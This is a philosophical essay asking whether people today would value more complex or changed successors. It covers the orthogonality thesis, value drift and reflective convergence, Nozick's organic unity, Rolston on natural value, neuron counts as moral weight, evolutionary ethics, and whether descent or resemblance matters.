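A more radical objection is that intelligence has no tendency to improve goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. A poisoner and a doctor may learn the same chemistry, and each becomes better at what they already wanted to do. Agents also have a reason to protect their goals, because they are less likely to achieve something once they stop wanting it. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, even if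 she knew she would be happy afterwards.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagree about how much the orthogonality thesis matters. Goertzel says the thesis may be true, but he is interested in which goals intelligent minds are *likely* to have. He proposes that intelligence and goals depend on each other in the actual world, so some goals are much more common than others among highly intelligent minds. He doubts, for example, that a superintelligence would keep the goal of calculating the digits of pi. Muehlhauser can't see why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid. A commenter adds that some humans happily devote their lives to pi.

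Goertzel is right that we can infer little about what to expect from the fact that something is possible. But even if intelligence affects goals, it might not lead to goals we would like. Hanson, for example, predicts that our descendants will simply want more descendants, and this is also a prediction about which goals will go with intelligence.

Human experience gives only limited support to the idea that reasoning improves goals. Psychologists have found that people often reason to defend judgements they have already made, though people in small groups sometimes change their minds when they can't justify a decision to the others. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that many people in Britain thought the slave trade immoral long before Britain abolished it, and that many in China thought the same of footbinding long before it ended. He thinks feelings of shame and honour finally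 gave these campaigns their momentum.

A middle position is that intelligence can't create goals from nothing, but reflection removes arbitrary ones. A woman who wants to relieve everyone's pain except that of people born on a Tuesday will probably drop the exception once she notices it and can find no reason for it. Descendants who reflected for longer might drop many exceptions we haven't noticed, and their goals might become more alike as they did so. They might even conclude that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

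This would work only for agents who mind being arbitrary. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard tells Hanson that anyone who criticises her own values as inconsistent is relying on another value, consistency. Hanson says that if someone insists her values needn't have any structure, we can't point to an inconsistency in them. Most humans have many vague and conflicting desires and dislike being inconsistent, so reflection can change us a good deal. A mind with one precise goal might have nothing to reconcile. It would benefit from dropping arbitrary beliefs, because false beliefs would get in its way, but dropping its goal wouldn't help it achieve that goal.

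People can also resolve an inconsistency in different ways. The woman could start caring about people born on a Tuesday, or stop caring about anyone. Someone who cares a little about strangers and a lot about her family could become more consistent by caring about everyone equally, or by caring only about her family.

### How far would reflective people agree?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and be strongly motivated to bring such a future about. It concludes that this is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, people may be unwilling to accept or act on a moral truth that seems alien to them. If it is false, there is no moral truth to draw people towards the same view, and humans have too little in common to reach one without it.

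Even close agreement might not be enough. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. They must still agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has yet had. If there is no fact about which experiences are best, Forethought sees no reason why their answers should match. They might also reflect differently. One might trust her intuitions while the other prefers simple theories, and one might let reflection change her more than the other would.

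Almost everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, but people with different values can agree on these because they are useful for almost any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about getting what she wants will both be glad of a cure for malaria. Once technology can provide a life designed to maximise either pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, they may want very different lives. People also come to agree by adjusting their views to fit in. In 1890, under intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that the church should prohibit polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

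Forethought compares reflection to walking. People who start from the same place and walk ten metres are still close together whichever way they go, but after 100 miles, small differences in direction leave them far apart. If each person's views wander at random across a plane from the same starting point, the typical distance between two people is about 1.4 times either person's distance from the start, and both distances grow with the square root of time. On this model, more reflection produces more disagreement. But the model assumes that nothing draws people towards the same view, which a moral realist would deny.

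Many people may not want to act on the conclusions they would reach through long reflection. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Most people would still buy the present. Similarly, politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and don't ask them whether it is mistaken. Even if intelligent machines could give our descendants excellent moral advice, our descendants might never ask for it.

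Forethought is more hopeful about bargaining. People who want a pleasant, familiar society could take our galaxy, and people who want as much happiness as possible could take the others, so both groups would get almost everything they want. But someone could demand concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

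Forethought also sets a more demanding standard than we need. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small disagreements can lose most of it. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of these arguments. But Forethought grants that a world driven by self-interest could be "staggeringly better" than today's and still fall far short of that standard. We might therefore be delighted with descendants who disagreed with us about many things.

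### Would earlier people approve of us?

We can ask what the foragers and farmers who came before us would have thought of us. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson lists things that ancient people would dislike about us. We no longer worship their gods, respect our family lines, or defer to our elders. We talk back to authority, indulge ourselves, and care more about romance than about duty to our families.

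The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more optimistic. He thinks an average ancient Greek would get over the shock and find much to value in our world. He argues that many Greeks worshipped Apollo for practical reasons and might not mind that we had stopped once they learned that the worship achieved nothing. Hanson replies that we should separate our greater powers from our changed values. A medieval farmer would surely be glad that few of our children die, but he could still be horrified by our empty churches.

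Earlier people would not disapprove of us more the further back we go, although the simple random walk predicts that they would. Hanson thinks that farming societies replaced foragers' values with obedience and respect for hierarchy, and that growing wealth is now partly reversing the change. On his account, we are more like farmers at work and more like foragers outside it, where we favour democracy, travel and sexual freedom. A forager might therefore approve of parts of our lives that would shock a medieval farmer, even though the forager's way of life is much older.

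The farmer's disapproval doesn't count against us by present values, since we don't share his values, but it may still be useful evidence. If he says that we leave old people lonely, we can check, and he may have noticed something we care about too. But if he is angry only that his lord's grandson has no special authority over us, most of us will be unmoved.

Hanson also asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone will be glad that the process that created them didn't give them different values. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values. Carlsmith asks instead whether the *Greeks* would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek. If we could convince Aristotle that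 slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

A change in values is learning if earlier people would endorse it once they understood the relevant facts and arguments, and drift if they would not. Many changes that we call progress gave people clear benefits they had previously lacked. Some slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were better off in slavery, and anyone who believed this could have learned that it was false. Others wanted to preserve the racial hierarchy itself, and correcting their factual beliefs might not have changed their minds. Changes in how much people value honour or how often they see their cousins are even harder to call learning, because nobody has identified a mistake that these changes corrected.

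Carlsmith thinks Hanson may be overestimating how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection. But if Hanson is right that they would reject our values even with full understanding, the change was a loss from their point of view. Carlsmith says we should then expect to be horrified by the values of future people, even on reflection, and he asks why that would be good.

The distinction matters because we can judge our successors by our present values or by idealised ones, meaning what we would care about if we knew more and had reflected well. Descendants who had learned a great deal might seem wrong to us now but right after reflection, while those whose values had drifted could seem wrong either way. A commenter on *Value evolution*, a LessWrong post, notes that working out what present people would want on reflection is different from predicting what future people will want. Even a perfect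 forecast of our descendants' opinions wouldn't show whether we should approve of them.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith raises problems for the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. One is indeterminacy. If different ways of reflecting would lead you to different values, your idealised selves may disagree about whether your descendants have improved. Another is passivity, since the view seems to make your values something to discover, when you may have to choose them. Someone who defends the future by appealing to idealised values must say which kind of reflection she means, because otherwise she can approve of almost any future by imagining a version of herself who likes it.

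In a discussion with Hanson, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests, in Lantz's paraphrase, that people's core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed little, while their ways of pursuing them have changed a lot. She wouldn't mind losing her taste for broccoli if she came to enjoy some other food instead. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubts that we know which of our values are basic. For example, people want both to be liked and to make money, but often they can't tell which they want for the sake of the other.

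Hanson uses music as an example. You might not mind if people forgot a particular song, as long as they still liked hip hop, or if they gave up hip hop but still liked music. You might even accept the loss of music if people enjoyed something else that was complex and took skill. Hanson can't find a principle for deciding where to stop accepting such losses. Grace answers that whatever you value, you have a reason to preserve it. This seems right, because we can recognise clear losses even without a sharp boundary. Grace gives the example of a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows. She is confident that it would lack whatever she cares about, even though she can't say exactly what that is.

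Hanson expects values to change much faster in future. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If each year in the model contained 50 times as many random moves, a century would bring as much drift as 5,000 years do now. Values at the start and end of that century would typically be about seven times as far apart as at today's pace. People might then live to see values that would once have belonged to their distant descendants, human or machine. But if the extra change came from better evidence and arguments, more of it would be learning rather than random drift.

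Grace asks whether we should delay such changes to gain more control over them. Hanson thinks this would be unfair to our descendants, who should be free to choose what they become, as we were. He makes the same argument for artificial minds in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). But we can let others choose their own values without expecting to like the result.

A reader of Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* hopes that we could learn to judge in detail which changes we would endorse before we allow large ones. Spending a million years on this would use only a thousandth of the next billion. Hanson doubts that delay would make much difference in the long run. If people in 1960 had thought about computers for 20 years before building any more, he says, they probably wouldn't have learned much, because we often have to do things to learn about them. That may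 also be true of values. But people can reject a disappointing computer without changing what they want from computers, whereas people who have adopted new values will use them to judge whether the change was a success.

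## Does value increase with complexity?

If the worth of a life depended on how complex the living thing is, our descendants' goals might not matter so much. A more complex being could then be worth more than we are even if its opinions appalled us. The argument needs some such link between complexity and value, because a forecast of greater complexity alone implies nothing about value.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed the best version of the claim in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He ranked people above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks, and thought most of us do the same. To explain this ranking, he proposed a property called organic unity, the degree to which a thing binds diverse material into one whole. A rock has little, because its grains merely stick together and half a rock is still a rock. A plant has more, because its roots and leaves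 keep each other alive. A person has a great deal, because a single life unites many organs and senses at any one time and many stages of growth and ageing over the years.

Organic unity needs variety as well as unity. Wang (2007) explains in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity* that Nozick thought that if two things are equally unified, the one with more diverse parts has more organic unity, and if they are equally diverse, the more tightly unified one has more. A heap of rubbish may be very diverse, but it has little organic unity because nothing holds its parts together, while a pure crystal is tightly unified but has little because its parts hardly vary.

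Nozick found the same pattern outside biology. We admire paintings that unite many colours, shapes and themes, and we prefer Newton's physics to Kepler's laws of planetary motion because it explains falling apples as well as planets. He didn't claim that organic unity explains everything we value, but he would have been more than happy if it accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in intrinsic value, and thought even 60 per cent would be a good start. Nobody has measured the figure. A blog post, *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021), points out that Nozick cites a few sources that support his rankings but doesn't survey the fields or discuss contrary views.

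The theory suits the argument about successors, because Nozick's evidence is the judgements people make. If organic unity explains most of those judgements, and if it keeps growing in our lineage, we should expect to value our successors. But the forecasts discussed so far are about complexity, which is only the diversity half of organic unity. McShea and Brandon's zero-force law, for example, predicts that parts will become more different, not that they will work together better. Nozick also thought that more diverse material is harder to unify. Suppose that organic unity equals diversity multiplied by unity. A creature with a diversity of 100 and a unity of 0.8 scores 80. If its descendants reach a diversity of 150 but their unity falls to 0.5, they score only 75.

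### Value without anyone to feel it

Nozick starts from human judgements, but the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks there was value in nature long before humans judged anything. Rolston (1994), in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, describes a bat that leaves her cave, catches 500 to 1,000 insects an hour, and returns to nurse her pup. She values the insects and the pup whether or not any human is there. Rolston argues that plants also have a good of their own, although they feel nothing. A tree heals its wounds and makes toxins against grazing animals. He accepts that nothing matters *to* the tree, but says that sunlight and soil matter *for* it, and he can't see how something could benefit a tree without being valuable to it.

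Rolston extends this to the whole history of life. The number of species has grown from zero to five million or more, and some lineages of single cells have led to animals that see, learn, feel pleasure and know that they exist. He thinks that a process able to produce all this is itself valuable, and that it would be foolish to value the products but not the process.

Many philosophers reply that there is no value without someone who values. Rolston answers that there was biology before there were biologists, so there can be value without valuers. But he also admits that there may be no tickle without somebody who is tickled, and his opponents think value is more like a tickle than like biology. Also, even if a thing has a good of its own, the world isn't necessarily better when that thing gets what it needs. Warm, crowded conditions are good for the bacterium that causes plague, but few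 of us think they make the world better.

Even if Rolston is right about plants, his argument doesn't show that value rises with complexity, because a bacterium maintains and defends its own life just as a tree does. Hurka writes in *Value Theory* that some philosophers conclude that every species' flourishing is equally valuable. The more traditional view is that a species' flourishing is worth more if the species has more complex or sophisticated capacities. Attfield (2016), in *Progress and directionality in science, the humanities, society and evolution*, tentatively takes this view of whales, dolphins and humans, while insisting that evolution resembles a branching bush and not a ladder with us at the top. Rolston's argument needs this traditional view as an extra premise, but the view restates the ranking we were trying to explain.

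Valuing evolution for what it produces also doesn't help us predict whether we would value future life. We would have less reason to value evolution if it started producing things we don't value, and we are trying to predict what it will produce.

### Random strings, onions and companies

Some kinds of complexity plainly have nothing to do with value. One common measure of the complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros. But printing a record of a million coin tosses, written as ones and zeros, usually takes a program about as long as the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in 1,000 such records can be shortened by more than ten digits. If value rose with this sort of complexity, nearly any record of coin tosses would be more valuable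 than a symphony stored in the same number of digits, and shuffling the letters of a novel would usually make it more valuable.

Nozick avoids this result by requiring unity, which a shuffled novel lacks despite having plenty of variety. Anyone who wants to base value on complexity should probably adopt a similar requirement.

A different problem is that the amount of DNA in a cell is a poor guide to how advanced an organism seems, as McShea noted of animals. An onion has about five times as much DNA per cell as a human, and a small fern from New Caledonia has about 50 times as much. Defenders of the argument can reply that much of this DNA is repetitive and has no known function, so it isn't the kind of complexity they meant. That's reasonable, but they need a reason to prefer another measure beyond the fact that it ranks humans above ferns. Otherwise their argument is circular in the way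 McShea warned about.

Companies and states are harder for Nozick to explain. A large company has many kinds of parts, including people, machines and contracts, and it coordinates them well enough to outlive all its founders. If we count levels of parts within wholes, it stands one level above its employees. Yet, as Bostrom noted, we close a company without regret once it no longer serves anyone. People can be deeply attached to their country, but few would say it should continue once it no longer did anyone any good.

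Nozick has two replies. He thinks we often can't compare the organic unity of things from different realms, so a company may rank neither above nor below a person. He also distinguishes organic unity from mere organisation. A concentration camp is highly organised, but he denies that this gives it value, because its aim is to destroy organic unity. The second reply doesn't help with a harmless company that has outlived its usefulness. It also gives an odd account of what is wrong with the camp, since most of us would mention the prisoners' suffering and deaths before any loss of unity.

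Wang also reports the philosopher Simon Hailwood's criticism that Nozick doesn't explain in enough detail how unity and diversity combine. An oppressive state may be tightly unified because it ignores the differences among its people. Nozick could say that such a state unifies little real diversity. But without a way to measure unity or diversity, we can't easily tell whether he has explained our dislike of the state or only redescribed it.

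Possible supporters of the theory agree that forests are valuable but disagree about whether organic unity is the reason. The 1993 dissertation *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* uses degree of organic unity as the basis for valuing non-human nature, and Hurka also thinks that the value of an ecosystem can be seen as a case of organic unity. But an ecosystem has no brain, genome or skin, and Rolston admits that its parts are much more loosely connected than those of an organism. If we ranked things by how tightly unified they are, a fox might rank above the forest it lives in. Rolston thinks we should instead judge a forest by how well it supports life and produces new species.

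Hurka raises the more basic problem that people can be thoroughly unified and still have bad lives or do terrible things. Someone in severe pain may have a body and mind that work together well. Pain often warns of damage, and it can disrupt a life, but it is bad even when it does neither. A man who spends years carrying out an intricate plan to hurt thousands of people may have more unified beliefs and goals than most of us. Organic unity may be one of the things we value, but these cases suggest that it isn't the only one or the most important.

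### Is it complexity or sentience that we value?

The everyday ranking of bacterium, worm, dog and human can't show whether we value complexity or likeness to us, because both rise in the same order. Intelligence and sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, probably do too. Adding a lizard between the worm and the dog wouldn't help. We need cases in which complexity and sentience don't increase together.

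| | Sentient | Not sentient |
|---|---|---|
| **Complex** | A dog or a human | An intricate machine that feels nothing |
| **Simple** | A creature with few kinds of part that feels pleasure and pain | A pebble |

We should rank the dog above the pebble whether we value complexity or sentience, so that comparison doesn't help us choose between the two theories. The machine and the simple creature do, because we should rank the machine higher if we value complexity and lower if we value sentience. If people could save only one of them from a fire, and nobody needed the machine, most would probably save the creature rather than let it burn in agony. Bostrom's society of trading modules is, like the machine, complex but not sentient, so anyone who thought it a dismal future has already given some evidence against the view that we value complexity.

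Complexity may still have some value. Hurka imagines that the last human alive can set off a bomb that will destroy all remaining life. Many people think this would be wrong, even though no human would be left to mind. In his version, animals would also die, so concern for sentience could explain this view. But suppose instead that only plants and microbes remain. People who still wouldn't set off the bomb must value something besides sentience. It might be complexity, but it might also be life itself, variety, beauty, or the chance that sentient animals will evolve again.

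On a combined theory, complexity matters only in beings that can feel. This has the same implications as the sentience theory for the machine and the simple creature, so to tell them apart we need to compare two beings that both feel but differ in complexity. For pain, extra complexity seems to add little. Hurka thinks an animal's pain should have similar value to a human pain of about the same intensity, though he allows that humans might give somewhat more weight to human pain.

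The combined theory is more plausible for good lives. Besides pleasure, many philosophers value knowledge, achievement and deep friendship, which require a fairly sophisticated mind. John Stuart Mill thought the pleasure of reading poetry was worth much more than an equally intense bodily pleasure. If he was right, a contented philosopher has a better life than an equally contented hamster. But a philosopher's body and brain don't need to have more kinds of parts than those of someone who has never read a poem, so even Mill's view doesn't imply that value rises with the complexity biologists measure.

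### Do more neurons mean more moral weight?

The argument would not need complexity to be valuable in itself if more complex brains had more of the experiences that matter. Neuron numbers are a tempting way to test this because scientists can count neurons. Humans have about 86 billion, chickens about 220 million and honeybees about one million. Some people who compare ways of helping animals have therefore used neuron counts as a stand-in for moral weight, meaning how much an animal's welfare matters compared with a human's.

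Adam Shriver's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, considers whether neurons might matter because they make an animal more intelligent, make its experiences more intense, or allow a large brain to contain more separate experiences. Shriver found the support for each link too weak for neuron counts alone to determine an animal's moral weight. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Men also have more neurons than women on average, but few people would conclude that men's pain matters more.

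Those who use neuron counts can answer that the brain plainly has something to do with experience, and that a rough measure is better than a guess. Shriver suggested keeping the counts but combining them with evidence about what animals can feel and do. Estimates for a chicken differ by a factor of more than 100 depending on the method. By neurons alone, a chicken would have less than 0.3 per cent of a human's weight. In 2023 Rethink Priorities combined many kinds of evidence and put the range between a chicken's best and worst possible experiences at about a third of a human's, though with very wide uncertainty.

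We should be even less sure about beings that don't exist yet. A descendant with ten times as many neurons as we have might feel things ten times as intensely, or no more intensely than we do. We also can't infer whether a being's life will go well from its high moral weight or its high place in the everyday ranking of creatures.

### Is complexity at least necessary?

Defenders of the argument can make a more modest and plausible claim, that rich experience requires complexity even though complexity doesn't guarantee it. A creature with no memory can't miss an old friend, and one that can't tell notes apart can't enjoy a tune. The table's simple creature that feels pleasure and pain may be impossible, and even if it could exist, its experiences would probably not be very varied.

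But the modest claim supports a much weaker forecast. If rich experience requires a certain level of complexity, humans have already reached it. Our successors would lose something if they fell below that level, but wouldn't necessarily gain anything by becoming more complex than we are. So the claim gives us a reason to hope that our descendants won't become as simple as *Sacculina*, but no reason to expect them to have better lives than ours.

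It also leaves open how many complex beings have rich experiences. Suppose our successors have a 50 per cent chance of being complex enough and, if they are, an 80 per cent chance of having rich experiences. Their overall chance of having both is 40 per cent. Now suppose that growing complexity raises their chance of being complex enough to 90 per cent, but competition favours efficient minds without feelings, so the chance that complex successors have rich experiences drops to 30 per cent. The overall chance then falls to 27 per cent, even though our successors are much more likely to be complex.

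Greater complexity may make both better and worse experiences possible, because more complex minds may have kinds of experience that simpler ones can't. Humans can feel shame, grief and dread of a death that is years away, and a mind with greater abilities might suffer in ways we can't imagine.

Suppose a life's value can range from −10 to +10 now, and growing complexity widens the range to −100 to +100. If the best and worst outcomes are equally likely, the expected value is zero in both cases. Hurka describes the view that a pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. If we count bad outcomes double, the expected value is −5 now and −50 after the change. More complex minds would then make the future ten times worse in expectation, unless they also made good outcomes more likely.

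Greater intelligence can reduce suffering as well. A child who understands that an injection will be over in a second may mind it less than a dog that only knows someone is holding it down. Intelligent beings can also invent anaesthetics. So complexity doesn't only make suffering worse, but how our successors use their abilities matters at least as much as how great those abilities are.

The history of animals suggests that the capacities for good and bad experience often grow together. Rolston (1992), in *Disvalues in Nature*, argues that without predators, animals would not have evolved fast running, keen eyesight and hearing, or advanced brains. He thinks the prey's pain is a real loss, but sees the predator's pleasure and the skills that evolve on both sides as compensation. Someone who cares mainly about individual animals may not accept this trade, because a gazelle eaten by a lion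 does not benefit from the better eyesight of later gazelles.

### Can evolution tell us what is better?

All the proposals so far judge the products of evolution by some standard of value, but a bolder approach takes the standard from evolution itself. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Herbert Spencer claimed that the conduct we call good is more evolved than the conduct we call bad. If "better" just meant "more evolved", our successors would be better than us as long as they kept evolving in the same direction, whether or not they were happy.

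G. E. Moore attacked this idea in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought goodness was a simple property that can't be defined in terms of anything else. His main argument was that whatever natural property we propose as the meaning of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. We can't sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, because that is part of what the word means. But someone who agrees that a creature is more evolved can still wonder whether it is better, without misunderstanding either word. Moore called the attempt to define goodness in such terms the naturalistic fallacy. He also pointed out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive, not of those fittest for some good purpose.

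Moore recognised that Spencer might have meant something less ambitious. Spencer also held that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. On that view, being more evolved might be a *sign* of goodness, if evolution tends to increase pleasure, but it isn't what makes something good. This version needs evidence that more evolved creatures enjoy their lives more, but it doesn't depend on a definition of "good".

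In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley complained that "fittest" sounds like "best", although what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, he said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic organisms. He also argued that a society makes moral progress by combating natural selection rather than imitating it. He thought evolution might explain how both our kind impulses and our cruel ones arose, but that it gives us no new reason to prefer the kind ones.

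Rolston argues that philosophers who find real evils in nature should be open to finding real goods there too. Many who deny that nature has objective value are willing to call natural selection cruel or wasteful. This is a fair criticism of those who treat the evil as an objective fact. But it doesn't help Spencer, because when we call something in nature good or bad, we are judging what evolution has produced by a standard that evolution didn't supply.

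Some recent philosophers of biology try to define "better" without relying on human values. Desmond, in *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, explains that natural selection can be said to produce better results in the sense that its winners are better competitors or better adapted to their surroundings. But he agrees with critics such as Stephen Jay Gould that this doesn't by itself give life an overall direction, because surroundings change. A woolly mammoth was better adapted to the cold than a modern elephant is, but it wasn't better in general.

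Desmond proposes a different kind of progress, which he calls unfolding. Food, light and danger vary across space and time, and living things can evolve to exploit that variation. Migrating birds, for example, fly to places where food is briefly so plentiful that they hardly need to compete with the birds that live there. Each new way of life also creates opportunities for others, as stationary plants did for grazing animals. Desmond therefore expects life as a whole to exploit more and more of the variation in its surroundings, even if some lineages evolve to exploit less.

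By this standard an octopus has progressed further than a clam, because it can detect and respond to many more patterns in its environment. But we can't rank every pair of species. An anglerfish and a mole respond to such different things that there may be no answer to which exploits more. Desmond also says that testing his trend would need separate work, and he states it for an idealised case with no lasting limits on what selection can achieve, so it isn't a forecast for our own lineage. Even if the trend holds, we might not like the results. For example, a parasite that evolved to infect people in every season would exploit more of the variation around it, but we would want to get rid of it.

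De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, defends a kind of value specific to living things, by which adaptation to local conditions can count as an improvement. She tentatively suggests evolvability, the capacity to evolve, as a standard for progress across all life. This standard may be useful to biologists, but the influenza virus is a problem for us partly because it evolves fast enough to keep evading our vaccines. Someone can accept her definition and still ask, as Moore would, whether we should want life to be more evolvable.

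Many philosophers now doubt that Moore's question proves as much as he thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is. Similarly, a property might turn out to *be* goodness even though the words differ in meaning. Nozick's theory is closer to such a discovery than to a definition, because he proposes organic unity as the best explanation of our judgements. But chemists had evidence that water is H2O, and someone who claims that goodness consists in being more evolved would need evidence too. They would also have to explain why we don't admire the influenza virus.

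Moore's objection shows that we can't infer "better" from "more evolved", but it doesn't refute the prediction that present humans would value more complex successors. Complexity could still be evidence of the things we already care about. How well this supports the prediction depends on how strong the connection has been and whether it is likely to last. Both are hard to judge from the animals we know, because their complexity is confounded with their sentience.

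## Does it matter whether future life descends from us or resembles us?

Parents don't usually love their children for being complex, and few would swap a child for a cleverer one. Many people similarly hope that humanity will have descendants, and would care less about an equally clever species that evolved from rats. If this preference is part of our present values, we might value our successors for their relation to us, however complex they turn out to be.

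Future life could be related to us in at least three ways. It could descend from people alive today through an unbroken line of reproduction. It could resemble us in mind or values, feeling what we feel or caring about what we care about. It could also continue our culture and projects by taking over things we began, such as a language, a science or an unfinished building.

In most families, descent, shared culture and resemblance go together, but one can easily occur without another. An adopted daughter can take over her parents' bakery without sharing any of their ancestors. A son separated from his parents at birth may not speak their language. Two strangers on different continents can have almost the same sense of humour although neither learned it from the other. The same could happen on a larger scale if our descendants had neither our culture nor our kind of mind, or if another species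 evolved minds like ours.

### How much does descent preserve?

A child gets half its DNA from each parent, and the average share from any one ancestor halves with each further generation, reaching one part in 1,024 after ten generations. DNA is inherited in large chunks, so many distant ancestors contribute none. *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?* (2013), a post by the geneticist Graham Coop on the blog gcbias, gives a rule of thumb for the DNA you received from one parent. Traced back k generations, it comes in about 22 + 33 × (k − 1) chunks, spread over 2^(k−1) ancestors on that parent's side.

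For ten generations, that makes 319 chunks and 512 ancestors. If the chunks are spread at random, each ancestor has about a 54 per cent chance of having contributed none. Coop puts the chance at about 82 per cent for twelve generations. These figures leave out the sex chromosomes and the small amount of DNA in mitochondria, and they assume that no relatives had children together. But they suggest that a woman with children today could have many descendants in 300 years who carry almost none of her DNA.

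Although the people alive now will together supply nearly all the DNA of their descendants ten generations from now, each person's share will be tiny. That matters to someone who hopes to pass on part of herself, but much less to someone who cares about humanity as a whole.

Geneticists also have to say which kind of relatedness they mean. Mathieson and Scally (2020), in *What is ancestry?*, distinguish the ancestors in your family tree from the smaller number who gave you DNA, and both from genetic similarity. Full siblings, for example, have the same family tree but inherit different selections of their parents' DNA.

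A cancer that spreads among dogs shows how little descent can guarantee. Dogs catch it when they mate, because living tumour cells pass from one animal to the other and grow there. In *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (2019), Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues studied 546 of these tumours from 43 countries. All of them descend from the cells of a single dog that probably lived in central or northern Asia about 6,200 years ago, give or take 2,000 years. Those cells have kept dividing in other dogs and have now reached every inhabited continent.

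The researchers describe this as a change from a many-celled animal to an asexual parasite. The founder may have been somebody's companion, but the tumour can't play or recognise a friend, and vets kill it when they can.

The tumour has also kept far more of the founder's DNA than a puppy would have. A puppy inherits half, whereas the first tumour cell began with a complete set. Across all 546 tumours combined, the researchers found about one single-letter change for every 300 letters of the protein-coding DNA they read. So the tumour has preserved the founder's DNA unusually well, but it has nothing that people value in dogs.

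Someone who values descent might reply that a line of cells doesn't count as a descendant, because descendants must be whole animals born to other animals. This restriction is reasonable, but it preserves what we value about dogs only because animals born to dogs are usually like dogs. The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* descends from swimming crustaceans by ordinary reproduction, yet its adults have no limbs or gut. A lineage can therefore lose what we value in it even if every generation reproduces in the ordinary way.

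### If octopuses had art and science

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future without detailed inheritance from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. Readers disputed this at length in the comments. One cared much less about octopuses than about humans, but more about octopuses than about microscopic paperclips, and expected natural selection to keep producing animals that feel pleasure and pain. Anyone who thinks such animals are worthless must explain how quickly value disappears as we look back through our ancestry, and whether chimpanzees and *Homo erectus* mattered.

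Another reader, gjm, distinguished two questions about other intelligent beings: whether we would care about their welfare, and whether they would share our values. The answers can differ, since most of us care about a dog in pain without expecting it to share our values.

One reader proposed a case in which humans die out and octopuses later evolve our kind of intelligence, with art, music and science that we would recognise. The reader said that this future would contain nothing of value, because no humans would be left to value it. It would be great for the octopuses, the reader said, but everything after our extinction would be irrelevant to human values.

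This reason is weak, because people often care about things that will happen after they die. A man can plant an oak for his village even if he will be dead before it gives shade. Similarly, we can value a future octopus civilisation now, and the absence of humans by then wouldn't show that we were wrong to value it.

On the other side, gjm imagined a switch that would decide whether the Earth had an octopus civilisation or no advanced civilisation after human extinction. gjm would pay something to choose the octopuses if sure that the switch worked. Making that choice requires thinking that the octopuses have some value, though not necessarily that they are as good as humans.

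gjm then tried to find out what descent adds. Suppose that humanity survives for millions of years and slowly changes, while keeping something like our values. Most of us would value that future. Now suppose that these people upload their minds into computers, and later return to bodies built with a new genetic material in place of DNA. Their biological link to us would be broken, but gjm would care about them just as much. Anyone who still prefers them to very similar octopuses must think that something like "causal descent" matters. gjm could see how someone might care about that, but didn't feel it was very important.

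The reader who had said no rejected some of these steps. This reader would value the uploaded future substantially less, and any future less the further it drifted from present values. But replacing DNA wouldn't matter to them if people's lives and experiences stayed the same. Their main test was whether someone like them could live in a future and find it fun rather than alien and bizarre.

That is a test of resemblance, and it gives a different reason for saying no. If we could enjoy the octopuses' music and argue about their science, their future should have some value, even if no humans were alive. The reader answered that such octopuses would be humans in funny suits, and that a future shaped by the goals of *actual* octopuses would be worth almost nothing. This is a fair warning about the example, because giving the octopuses art and science already makes them much more like us. But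 it also means that the disagreement is mostly about how much the octopuses would resemble us, rather than whether they descended from us.

Whether we could enjoy living somewhere is also a separate question from how well its inhabitants live. A rich visitor might have had a wonderful time in ancient Rome while being served by slaves.

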